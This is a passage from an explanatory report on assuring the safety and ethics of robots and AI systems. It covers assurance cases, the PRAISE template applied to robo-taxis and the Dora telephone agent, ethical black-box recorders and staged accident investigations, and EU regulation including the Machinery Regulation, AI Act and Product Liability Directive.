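If the car brakes only when the probability of a person is above 50%, it will brake in the first frame but not in the second. With a threshold of 20%, it would brake in both, but it would also brake more often for real road signs, throwing its passengers against their seat belts. This seemingly technical setting determines how much discomfort passengers must accept to protect pedestrians.

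Ethics sometimes also limits what proof researchers can gather. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best test would be to follow its advice and compare the results with ordinary treatment, but bad advice could seriously harm patients. Researchers instead estimated from past records how well its advice would have worked, which is safer but less convincing.

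Matthias described the responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing it during design through "reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People who have technical knowledge and nothing to gain from the outcome first judge borderline cases, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They then compare their judgements with moral principles and practical facts, and revise whichever seems wrong until all three fit together. This helps the designers understand what they are asking the machine to do, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for its design. The method does not cover what happens after the design phase.

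The liability gap concerns compensation. If a careless porter at the hospital runs a trolley into a patient, English law makes the hospital liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. A robot is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong, so this rule doesn't cover injuries caused by robots. The patient would have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing or maintaining the robot, or claim against the manufacturer, which is often hard when the robot learned the behaviour that caused the injury. Replacing porters with robots may therefore shift part of the cost of accidents to patients without anyone having decided that this is fair. For this reason, Burton and colleagues want liability law to be neutral between people and machines.

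These examples show that engineers make moral choices during technical work. Proof is still possible, because once people have agreed on a 20% threshold, a test can establish how often the car overlooks someone. The division by level therefore still seems the best working rule, as long as engineers ask for any number they need that isn't in the specification instead of making it up. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a similarly moderate view of safety engineering in *The Safety of Autonomy*, where they hold that existing processes remain valid but autonomy requires additional methods.

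### How an assurance case works

Engineers already use assurance cases to connect a general claim to particular tests. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires them for the electronics in vehicles.

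The parcel conveyor is simple enough for a small example with invented figures:

- Claim: when someone opens the guard, the belt stops before a hand can reach the roller.
- Setting: one workshop with trained adults, where the guard is 80 cm from the roller.
- Strategy: show that the claim holds when the guard's switch works, then show that it holds when the switch is broken.
- Sub-claims: the belt stops within 0.3 seconds, a hand needs at least 0.4 seconds to reach the roller, and a second switch stops the belt just as quickly if the first one fails.
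- Evidence: the stopping times from a few thousand openings, a measurement of the distance, and a test with the first switch disconnected.
- Assumptions: nobody's hand moves faster than 2 metres per second, and nobody tapes down the switches.

Each level of an assurance case gives reasons for the one above, so a critic can say exactly where the argument fails. For example, she might accept all the stopping times but point to a roll of tape beside the conveyor. The reasons are "defeasible", meaning that new evidence can overturn them, so an assurance case gives people good grounds for confidence but not a mathematical proof.

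Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram of connected boxes. A common format is Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s and based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument.

### The PRAISE pattern and the robo-taxi

Porter and colleagues use the same method for ethics. Their template is called principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE), and its top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its purpose and in its setting. They call a use acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Their example is an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis carrying passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

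The same four principles of medical ethics that van de Poel used support the top claim:

| Principle | Claim | Example from the robo-taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The taxis benefit people | Passengers get around more easily |
| Non-maleficence | They cause no unjustified harm | They don't injure pedestrians or invade their privacy |
| Respect for autonomy | They don't unduly constrain people | Passengers can stop a taxi that malfunctions |
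| Justice | Benefits, risks and constraints are fairly shared | Human taxi drivers get compensation or retraining |

A supporting principle, transparency, covers what people need to know to check these claims, both how the machine works and why its makers built it that way.

The assessors start by listing who is affected and how. For the taxis, the groups are passengers, other people in the area, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The assessors record each group's benefits, remaining risks and any constraints on its autonomy in three tables, then use the tables to judge whether the distribution is just.

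The assessors first look for unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group may bear only risks, so if pedestrians gain nothing from the taxis, someone has to improve the balance of risk and benefit for them. If that is impossible, the taxis should stay off the road. The assessors then check whether the service would entrench existing inequality, for instance because residents on low incomes have to go further to find affordable transport.

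Finally, a mixed team and the affected people or their representatives use reflective equilibrium to negotiate what remains. They might accept the taxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. Justice comes directly under the top claim because the total benefit can be large even when one group only loses, as the hospital's patients might.

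### From the top claim to a braking test

Porter and colleagues don't take their example down to individual tests, so the lower part of this chain is invented:

- No affected person could reasonably reject the taxis.
- The taxis' benefits, risks and constraints are fairly shared.
- The taxis cause no unjustified harm to pedestrians.
- If a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead, the taxi stops in time in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.
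- At its normal speed, the taxi needs less than 15 metres to stop.

People have to argue for the claims about fairness and unjustified harm. Technical proof begins with the claim about stopping within 15 metres in 999 cases out of 1,000, which an engineer can test. Testing can't determine what those two figures should be, because they depend on which pedestrians the city wants to protect and how many failures it will tolerate.

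The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the taxi's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how quickly the taxi slows down once they do. With a delay of half a second, and braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 11.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 26.2 m |

At 30 km/h the taxi stops in time, but at 50 km/h it would still be going about 32 km/h when it reached the pedestrian, even on a dry road. Engineers can check these figures on a track. To support the claim about 999 cases, they would need about 3,000 random trials without a failure, by the same rule as for learned systems. Those trials would also have to test whether the software can detect the pedestrian, because good brakes don't help if it classifies the pedestrian as a road sign.

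The results may reopen the moral question. If a child runs out from between parked cars only 8 metres away, even 30 km/h is too fast. At 20 km/h the taxi stops within about 6 metres on a wet road, but every passenger has a slower journey. Or the council could ban parking along the route, but residents with cars would lose those spaces.

### Where measurement runs out

Porter and colleagues divide respect for autonomy into two kinds of control. Physical control means that people can stop or avoid a taxi that goes wrong. Researchers can measure most of this, for example by timing how long passengers take to find and press the stop button. Rational control is harder to measure. It requires that the taxi doesn't manipulate or deceive people, that it responds to considerations they would endorse, and that they have a chance to give informed consent.

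In one of their examples, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. A possible chain, again with invented lower steps, is:

- The taxis don't unduly constrain their passengers' autonomy.
- They respond to considerations that passengers would endorse.
- A passenger alone at night can refuse to share.
- The taxi offers this choice before every shared stop and obeys the answer.

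Engineers can test the last step on a thousand journeys, and a survey can show how many passengers noticed the choice and felt free to use it. But if 95% felt free, the survey can't determine whether the other 5% were under an *undue* constraint. If refusing to share adds £10 to the fare, the accounts will show how many people paid but not whether it was wrong to charge them. A passenger might also refuse because of the other person's skin colour, a preference the taxi probably shouldn't obey. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may care about conflicting considerations. They assume these considerations should be well reasoned as far as possible, and leave the meaning of "undue" open to debate.

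In the braking example, people can agree on a number and test against it, but for autonomy someone still has to judge the result after the measurements are in. The measurements are mainly useful for showing that a claim is false. If half the passengers never saw the choice on the screen, nobody can seriously claim that they were free to refuse.

Porter and colleagues would accept consent from trustworthy regulators on behalf of pedestrians, because nobody can ask each pedestrian individually. This is practical, but it replaces the pedestrian's own choice with a judgement about whom to trust.

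### Which principles have usable measures

The taxi example might exaggerate the problem if researchers had already developed good measures of autonomy. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, looked for measures of 11 ethical principles in computing research and found 791 in 257 articles. Some measures belong to more than one principle:

| Principle | Measures | Share |
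|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven together | 79 | about 10% |

The other seven are freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. So three of the four core principles in PRAISE are among the least measured.

There are many fairness measures, but nearly nine in ten assess a model or its outputs, so justice may be less well covered than it seems. A typical one might show that a detector misses people with darker skin more often. This finding is important, but it doesn't help decide what the city owes its taxi drivers.

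A measure also needs a threshold before anyone can use it to pass or fail a system. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the articles that gave one discussed where the threshold should be. A common rule in fairness work is that a disadvantaged group should be selected at least 80% as often as the most advantaged group. Checking a system against this rule takes only arithmetic, but someone had to choose the 80% figure. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

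The review excludes robots and other systems with bodies, so it is a poor guide to physical harm, which engineers can measure using forces, speeds and stopping distances. But there is little reason to think that autonomy and dignity are easier to measure in systems with bodies. The review also counts privacy and fairness separately from non-maleficence, although PRAISE includes privacy and discrimination under harm. The main search covered articles up to August 2023, so newer measures are missing. Google funded the review and employed two of its five authors, but the results are unflattering to the industry.

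### A trial on a telephone agent

The first real product on which PRAISE was tried, Dora, also has no body. It is an automated voice agent that phones patients, for example after cataract surgery, to find out whether they need to see a clinician. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts in Britain had commissioned it. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports interim findings from four workshops that applied the template to Dora.

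Dora came with more evidence than most new products, and a hospital could easily have looked no further. In one study, it flagged 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged and correctly cleared 86% of the others. In another, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median score for willingness to recommend it was 9 out of 10.

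The workshops drew attention to the risks to clinicians, which had received less thought than the risks to patients, hospitals and the developer. If Dora handles the easy calls, trainees lose practice and experienced staff may see only difficult cases, which could wear them out sooner. Individual clinicians generally can't refuse to work with Dora, because their employer decides that, yet they might be blamed for its mistakes. Kaas and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the damage in a crash. They suggest that hospitals state clearly who is responsible for what and give clinicians chances to develop their skills.

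They also noticed that some patients might get worse care, such as those who speak little English or have more complicated needs. One suggested remedy was to let patients choose a call from a human.

In other respects, the trial ran into the same problems as the taxi example. The participants could not settle whether the constraints on clinicians were undue, partly because clinicians in a public health service already follow many procedures that they didn't choose. Their finding that no group had an unacceptable combination of roles depends on these constraints being tolerable. They also had no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills. And some benefits conflict with control, because a clinician can't supervise 80 simultaneous calls.

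Kaas and colleagues conclude that the template is hard to apply but that using it revealed problems people might otherwise have overlooked. That is plausible, although nobody assessed Dora with another method for comparison. Three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer, and representatives of patients and frontline clinicians were to join only in later workshops. It is unclear whether those workshops produced published results, or whether anyone has tried PRAISE on a robot that can collide with people.

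### Developers who argue for the conclusion they want

A developer usually starts an assurance case already hoping to sell the product, which makes it tempting to look for favourable evidence and to stop once every box in the diagram is full. But the developer also knows the machine best, so leaving out the developer's engineers would weaken the argument.

The usual reply is to have someone else check the work. Porter and colleagues want an independent party, such as an ethicist, at the negotiations about fairness so that the loudest and richest parties don't dominate. *E-LENS* (2025), a design for ethics assurance cases, includes separate "ethics validators" who check the supplier's evidence. An outsider can also challenge a written argument more easily than a general assurance that the company takes ethics seriously.

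Third-party checks are promising but largely unproven. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes trials of one such process on a tool for tagging business documents and a system for allocating housing resources, along with interviews with experts. The results don't show conclusively that the process works overall.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could fracture*). Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the complaint describes impact tests on the F.02 model that measured more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull.

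Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Futurism reports that the gash was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News reports three quarters. Figure AI dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower who warned that startup's robots could fracture* (2025). The company denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance, as Notebookcheck reports in *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*.

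These are allegations in a lawsuit, and losing a job after a dispute doesn't show who was right. But the case for independent checking holds either way. If Gruendel is right, the company removed the person whose job was to challenge its safety claims. If Figure AI is right, its account would be much easier to believe if an outside laboratory had measured the forces, as Fraunhofer IPA did with the Unitree G1. An ethicist on the company's payroll would be little better placed than a safety engineer, so in both cases it would help to have a checker who can see the test data and whom the company can't dismiss.

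### Who decides that an objection is unreasonable

People can object to anything, so Porter and colleagues count only reasonable objections. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people judging an arrangement should look for terms that others with the same aim could not reject. By this standard, a manufacturer that rejects every plan that lowers its profits isn't being reasonable, but a taxi driver who objects to losing his living probably is.

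People can disagree widely about the cases in between. Suppose the city offers the driver six months' retraining, and he says he is 58 and wants to keep driving. Some people would call his refusal reasonable, and others would say that no technology could ever pass a test that allowed such refusals. No measurement will settle that disagreement. The danger is that the people running the meeting may call an objection unreasonable only because it is inconvenient for them.

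Porter and colleagues considered asking everyone to reason as if they didn't know their own place in society, as Rawls proposed. They thought it more practical to give people a shared aim and hold them to it, with the most vulnerable groups properly represented. This helps, but the final claim is then only as good as the discussion that produced it. If no taxi drivers take part, the group's agreement is weak evidence of what taxi drivers could reasonably reject.

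The choice of whom to invite is contested. Porter and colleagues ask whether the affected people include future generations and the workers who mine the taxis' raw materials or label their training images. Including everyone would make the assessment unmanageable, but a narrow list could let a system pass even though it seriously harms people left off.

The best defence of the template is that the same disagreements exist without it. A company that launches its taxis without using it has still decided that the driver's objection doesn't count, but hasn't had to write down why. If the assessors can't agree, they can record that. This would be less satisfying than a completed diagram, but more useful to a council deciding whether to license the service.

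### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

In a diagram, a box backed by 3,000 brake tests looks the same as a box backed by a short conversation with five passengers. Even good evidence can support the top claim less than it seems to. If that claim needs ten independent sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten are true. Real sub-claims are often correlated, which can raise that figure, but six groups with several risks each will produce more than ten sub-claims.

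Weak evidence is harder to find in a long argument. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) warns against filling an argument with things that aren't arguments, such as project plans and descriptions of how people worked. Porter and colleagues note that too much information can distract people from a developer's bad intentions. They want assurance cases to contain the right amount of true, relevant and clear information, but admit that nobody has established how to determine that amount.

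A partial remedy is to separate the argument that the taxis are acceptable from the argument that the evidence deserves trust. Readers can then see that the claim about brakes is strong and the claim about free choice is weak. Assessors can also mark uncertainty in the tables of benefits, risks and constraints before anyone negotiates over them. The Dora trial devoted one workshop to uncovering hidden assumptions, such as the belief that patients will be healthier because Dora treats every call consistently.

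Even the safety part of the argument remains incomplete for AI-based systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps to close before these systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. York's engineers are still revising their methods, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published version 1.1 of their *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July.

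It would also help if whoever writes a case had to state, before the trials begin, which results would make them withdraw each important claim. For the claim about the brakes, that might be a single failure in 3,000 trials. For the claim that passengers are free to refuse, it might be that one in ten didn't know they had a choice. The second threshold is much harder to justify than the first, but writing it down gives the passengers something definite to dispute.

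## Records, accident investigation and legal duties

Even a robot with a good assurance case will sometimes hurt someone, and people will then want to know what happened. Dozens of people may see a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian outside a railway station, but if a care robot fails an old woman who lives alone, the best evidence may be whatever the robot has stored.

### What an ethical black box records

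Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state. The demand for a recorder dates from 2006, but Winfield and Jirotka named the device and made it a research programme. They argue that investigators need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield calls for a law requiring one in every robot.

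Winfield's team built several model recorders, including one for the small e-puck robot and another for the MIRO robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard for recorders in robots that interact with people, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). They chose the word "ethical" because they think using such robots without a recorder is irresponsible.

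Under the draft, one record names the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details, which also helps an injured person find out whom to approach. Most of the other records hold operating data:

- Movement: the position that the controller ordered for each motor, and the position that the motor reached.
- Sensing: touch, distance and temperature readings, sound clips and still pictures.
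- Conversation: the user's commands and the robot's replies, as text.
- Decisions: a code for the robot's next action, with a reason if there is one.
- Condition: the battery level and the WiFi connection.

Storing both the commanded and actual motor positions helps investigators locate a fault. If the controller ordered an arm to stop and the arm kept moving, the fault is probably mechanical. If the controller never gave the order, the investigator should look at the software. But the only operating data the draft requires are labels, times and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing either position.

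The suggested recording intervals are also rather long. By default, the recorder might store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a picture every 10 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 2 m between readings and 10 m between pictures, so it could bump into a patient and move on without recording the contact. A better recorder would sample much more often whenever the robot brakes hard or touches something.

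When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, but a robot could keep far more. At the picture size in the draft's example, one picture every 10 seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a cheap 64-gigabyte card would last more than a week. How long to keep the data therefore depends mostly on privacy.

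The draft does less to prevent tampering. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. But the draft describes the checksum on each record as non-cryptographic, so, as with the exoskeleton's updates, it doesn't stop deliberate changes. That matters because the maker and the operator have the easiest access to the recorder and may have the most to lose. Cryptographic signatures would make later changes much easier to detect.

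The draft also does not settle who may read the records. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed the choice of data, the time window and privacy as questions for research. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), too, leaves designers to decide what to record and where to store it.

### Why a record may not explain a learned decision

A recorder works best with a robot that follows explicit rules. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and stores the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can then check the distance readings to see whether anything was there.

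*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicts that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would show an investigator exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the robot has a separate module that weighs its options step by step, but a learned system may have no such steps to record. Suppose a delivery robot hits a child because its detector gave only a 26% probability that the child was a person. The recorder can store the picture, the 26% and the decision not to brake, but these don't explain the low figure, which depends on a huge number of values adjusted during training. Asking a language model for the reason doesn't solve the problem, because it may produce a convincing one that played no part in the robot's movement.

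A good record lets engineers repeat the robot's decision. If they have the exact picture and the same version of the software, they can run the detector again, change the lighting or the child's clothes in the picture, and see which change makes the robot brake. This can reveal what the detector was sensitive to, which is often enough to prevent the next accident. But a recorder that takes a picture every 10 seconds will rarely have the right one. If the robot learns while it works, the recorder must also save the learned values as they were when the decision was made.

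### Rose's fall

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, worked through a fictional accident on paper to show how investigators might use a recorder. Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. Her neighbour Barbara finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot has not raised the alarm, and a paramedic sees it wandering around the flat for no apparent reason.

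The investigators photograph the flat and interview the witnesses. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. She wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet. Barbara was too shocked to notice the robot. The manager explains how the complex sets up its smart homes, and Rose's doctor says she has become more forgetful but is generally healthy. Michelle, the cleaner, noticed nothing unusual, but she mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant during her weekly clean, which makes her an important witness.

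The team then reads 24 hours of data from the recorder. The robot had been losing its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors, including around the time of the fall, and its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors. The data does not show the fall. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

To organise these facts, the team uses why-because analysis. Investigators list what happened, and what should have happened but didn't, and connect the items in a diagram of causes. They test each connection by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one. The diagram for this case shows two accidents. The robot did not cause Rose's fall, but it failed to raise the alarm, and all four ways of doing so had broken down:

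| How the robot could have learned of the fall | Why it didn't |
|---|---|
| Rose calls out | The robot was too far away to hear her |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them |
| The flat's sensors detect the fall | The connection to the hub had failed |
| Rose uses her bracelet | She wasn't wearing it, and it also depended on the hub |

The test shows that the alarm would have failed even if Rose had been wearing her bracelet. Without the test, a hurried investigator might have blamed her for forgetting the bracelet. The connection to the hub mattered most, because without it the robot could not have called for help even if it had detected the fall.

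Winfield and colleagues' top recommendation is therefore a backup connection through the mobile phone network. They consider it just as important that a robot that loses its connection alert a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. They also recommend that the hub be able to make emergency calls by itself, that the robot have better microphones, and that it remind Rose to wear her bracelet. Their last recommendation, that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on the robot, is less convincing. The complex requires disinfectant to control infection, so a robot that tolerates it would be safer than one that cannot be disinfected.

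The case is weak evidence for the recorder, because the same people invented the accident, the witnesses and the data. Real investigators might have missed the disinfectant or found the data unreadable. The paper also does not discuss that disinfectant probably damages sensors over weeks, a decline too slow to show in 24 hours of data. The fictional investigators found that cause because they talked to the cleaner.

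### What happened when people staged accidents

The next step was to act out accidents with real robots. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan in which an actor would play the injured user, and the scene would be witnessed by a neighbour and a paramedic who didn't know that there would be an accident. Outside investigators would then have one day to work out what had happened from the recorder's data and the written statements.

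RoboTIPS, the project behind this work, describes two later trials. In July 2022, five volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot with pre-programmed behaviour, and two investigators correctly identified the robot's role. The second trial, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned a girl so attached to her robot dog that she suffered when a software virus changed its behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, nobody acted out the harm to the girl. Using only testimony and the recorder's data, the investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. A recorder may therefore help explain ethical hazards that involve psychological harm and leave no visible damage.

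The third trial, in February 2024, produced the most informative mistakes. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged it in a mock warehouse and describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the scenario, Paul wears a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on unsupervised. A box falls on his face, and colleagues find him unconscious.

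The investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't. But the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion because a fault that day had stopped the recorder from storing the signals from Paul's muscles. The recorder also stored data only once per second, and a shove can take less than a second.

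The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. All the data dropped to zero when Paul fell, which Winfield and colleagues call clear and unambiguous evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were correct, because the organisers had disconnected it. But later in the same paper, Winfield and colleagues point out that zeros could also mean the recorder had failed, and they propose a regular "heartbeat" signal to distinguish the two. Part of the recording had already failed that day, so the investigators had less reason to be sure than the paper suggests.

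They also found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. Afterwards they thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews to ask better questions. But they also thought starting with the data was risky, because data can be persuasive even when incomplete. For example, an investigator who had first learned from the data that the power failed might never have asked why Paul was working unsupervised.

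These trials show that people can use a recorder in an investigation, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without the recorder's data. The lead investigator in 2024, Carl Macrae, had helped write the 2020 study. A fairer test would assign the same accident to several independent teams and give the recorder's data to only half of them.

### Learning from an accident or finding someone to blame

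Winfield and Jirotka wanted the recorder to help establish accountability and responsibility. The 2020 study they co-wrote uses aviation as its model, where investigators separate finding causes from assigning blame. Information from a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, so that pilots and engineers can speak openly.

These two aims can conflict. If anything in the recorder can be used against its maker in court, the maker has a reason to record as little as possible. But if the data can be used only for learning, Rose may be unable to prove that the robot failed her. A reasonable compromise is to protect what witnesses tell safety investigators but give injured people access to the recorder's data. Witnesses need protection because a cleaner, for example, may keep quiet about the disinfectant if she fears losing her job. The recorder's data don't depend on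 anyone's willingness to speak, and a legal minimum would stop the maker from recording too little.

The 2020 study found no agency that investigates accidents with social robots, as agencies do for aircraft. According to the study, Britain's care and workplace regulators probably lacked the expertise to investigate them. It recommends a team of three independent experts, one each in accident investigation, human-robot interaction and robot technology, with a manager from the place of the accident and an engineer from the manufacturer. The engineer's knowledge is hard to replace, but because the engineer has a stake in the result, they should explain the data and leave the conclusions to the others.

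Regular reporting would help even without a new agency. American regulators collected 10,624 reports on surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. By contrast, the study identified only one accident with a shopping-mall security robot, through a newspaper report that the robot had bruised a child's leg.

### Traceability against privacy at home

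Rose's recorder stored her location and that of anyone else in her flat, so it also tracked Barbara and Michelle, neither of whom had bought a robot. An investigator could use the data to check Michelle's account of her cleaning, but her employer could also use it to check whether she had stayed for the full hour. The draft standard lists improving the robot among the recorder's benefits, which gives the maker a reason to collect data even when there has been no accident.

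One remedy is to store the data in the robot instead of sending them to the maker. A breach of a cloud service then can't expose data from thousands of homes at once, but a burglar can steal the robot and a fire can destroy the only copy. Encryption helps protect the data from a burglar if the key isn't stored with them.

Short retention also protects people, but how short it can be depends on how soon someone notices an accident. A car recorder can keep only the last 30 seconds because a crash triggers it to save them. Rose's robot never detected her fall, so nothing would have triggered its recorder to save the data. If Barbara had been away for the weekend, a recorder with a 24-hour memory would have overwritten the data from the fall before anyone found Rose.

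The robot could also record less detail. Storing "person 80 cm ahead" instead of a photograph would be enough to check many braking decisions. But such an entry contains only what the robot detected. If its perception fails and it mistakes a person for a coat stand, the investigator needs the more intrusive photograph to discover the error.

It seems best to protect data more strictly the more they reveal. A robot like Rose's might keep records of battery levels, faults and lost connections for several months, which would also show sensors slowly getting worse. It could keep pictures and sound for a few days and delete them unless someone reports an accident. To open these recordings, an investigator might need both an official key and one held by Rose or someone she trusts, and the recorder should log every access. The two-key rule would need an exception if Rose were dead or the person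 she trusted were a suspect.

Engineers can make sure that deletion and access work this way, but they can't decide whether a better investigation justifies keeping a few days of pictures from an old woman's home. Rose should have a say, and so should her regular visitors, because she can't consent on their behalf.

### From voluntary transparency to law

A maker who wants to go beyond a recorder can use IEEE 7001, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' 2022 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users, bystanders and accident investigators, because an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to Rose. A care home could require a particular level in its contract, but the standard doesn't oblige anyone to offer it.

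The European Union has made much of the 2006 list binding, though in separate laws:

| EU law | Applies from | Main demands covered |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety, with some security and traceability |
| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Safety, traceability and human oversight |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Security, with some privacy |
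| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation |

Data protection law covers much of the privacy demand and applies alongside all four.

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to assess each machine's risks, document how it meets the safety requirements, and mark it with their name and a serial or other identifying number. Most makers may check their own machines, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. If a machine turns out to be dangerous, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it, and national authorities can enforce this.

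The regulation also comes close to requiring an ethical black box. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. Logs of changes to safety software must remain available for five years. But these records serve only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, and the regulation gives Rose no right to read them.

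**Artificial intelligence.** A robot that uses machine learning to detect people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes most of this overlap by leaving such machines mainly to the Machinery Regulation. It also requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a maker should in principle need only one conformity assessment, but that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. This caution is reasonable because the general safety requirements will apply for more than a year before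 the detailed AI requirements have to.

Whether AI counts as a safety component also depends on its purpose. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A delivery robot's person detector would clearly count as a safety component, but software that greets patients in the morning probably wouldn't.

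A robot like Ari, which watches its user's face for signs of loneliness, could come under a different part of the Act, which lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, but a maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before then may keep selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from redesigning existing products, but also gives them an incentive to release models before the deadline.

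**Security.** The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, but excludes some that have their own rules, such as medical devices. A maker must design the product securely, limit the data it processes, and repair flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also give outsiders a way to report flaws, so Hypershell could no longer refuse such reports for products covered by these duties. When attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, the maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. Most makers can assess their own products, but makers of connected toys that talk or film need an outside check unless they have followed recognised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

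**Compensation.** Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and a court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can't escape liability merely because nobody predicted what the robot would learn, which answers much of the worry about a responsibility gap, at least for compensation.

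Proof is still difficult, so a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. This would let Rose obtain the recorder's data if she had a plausible claim. However, a company can disclose only the evidence it has. A court may also ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases, which reduces the advantage of recording nothing but probably doesn't remove it. A legal minimum for what robots must record would be more reliable.

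The EU has not adopted the most ambitious proposals of 2017. It has no general register of advanced robots, and it does not recognise robots as electronic persons that can owe compensation.

### A different answer across the Irish Sea

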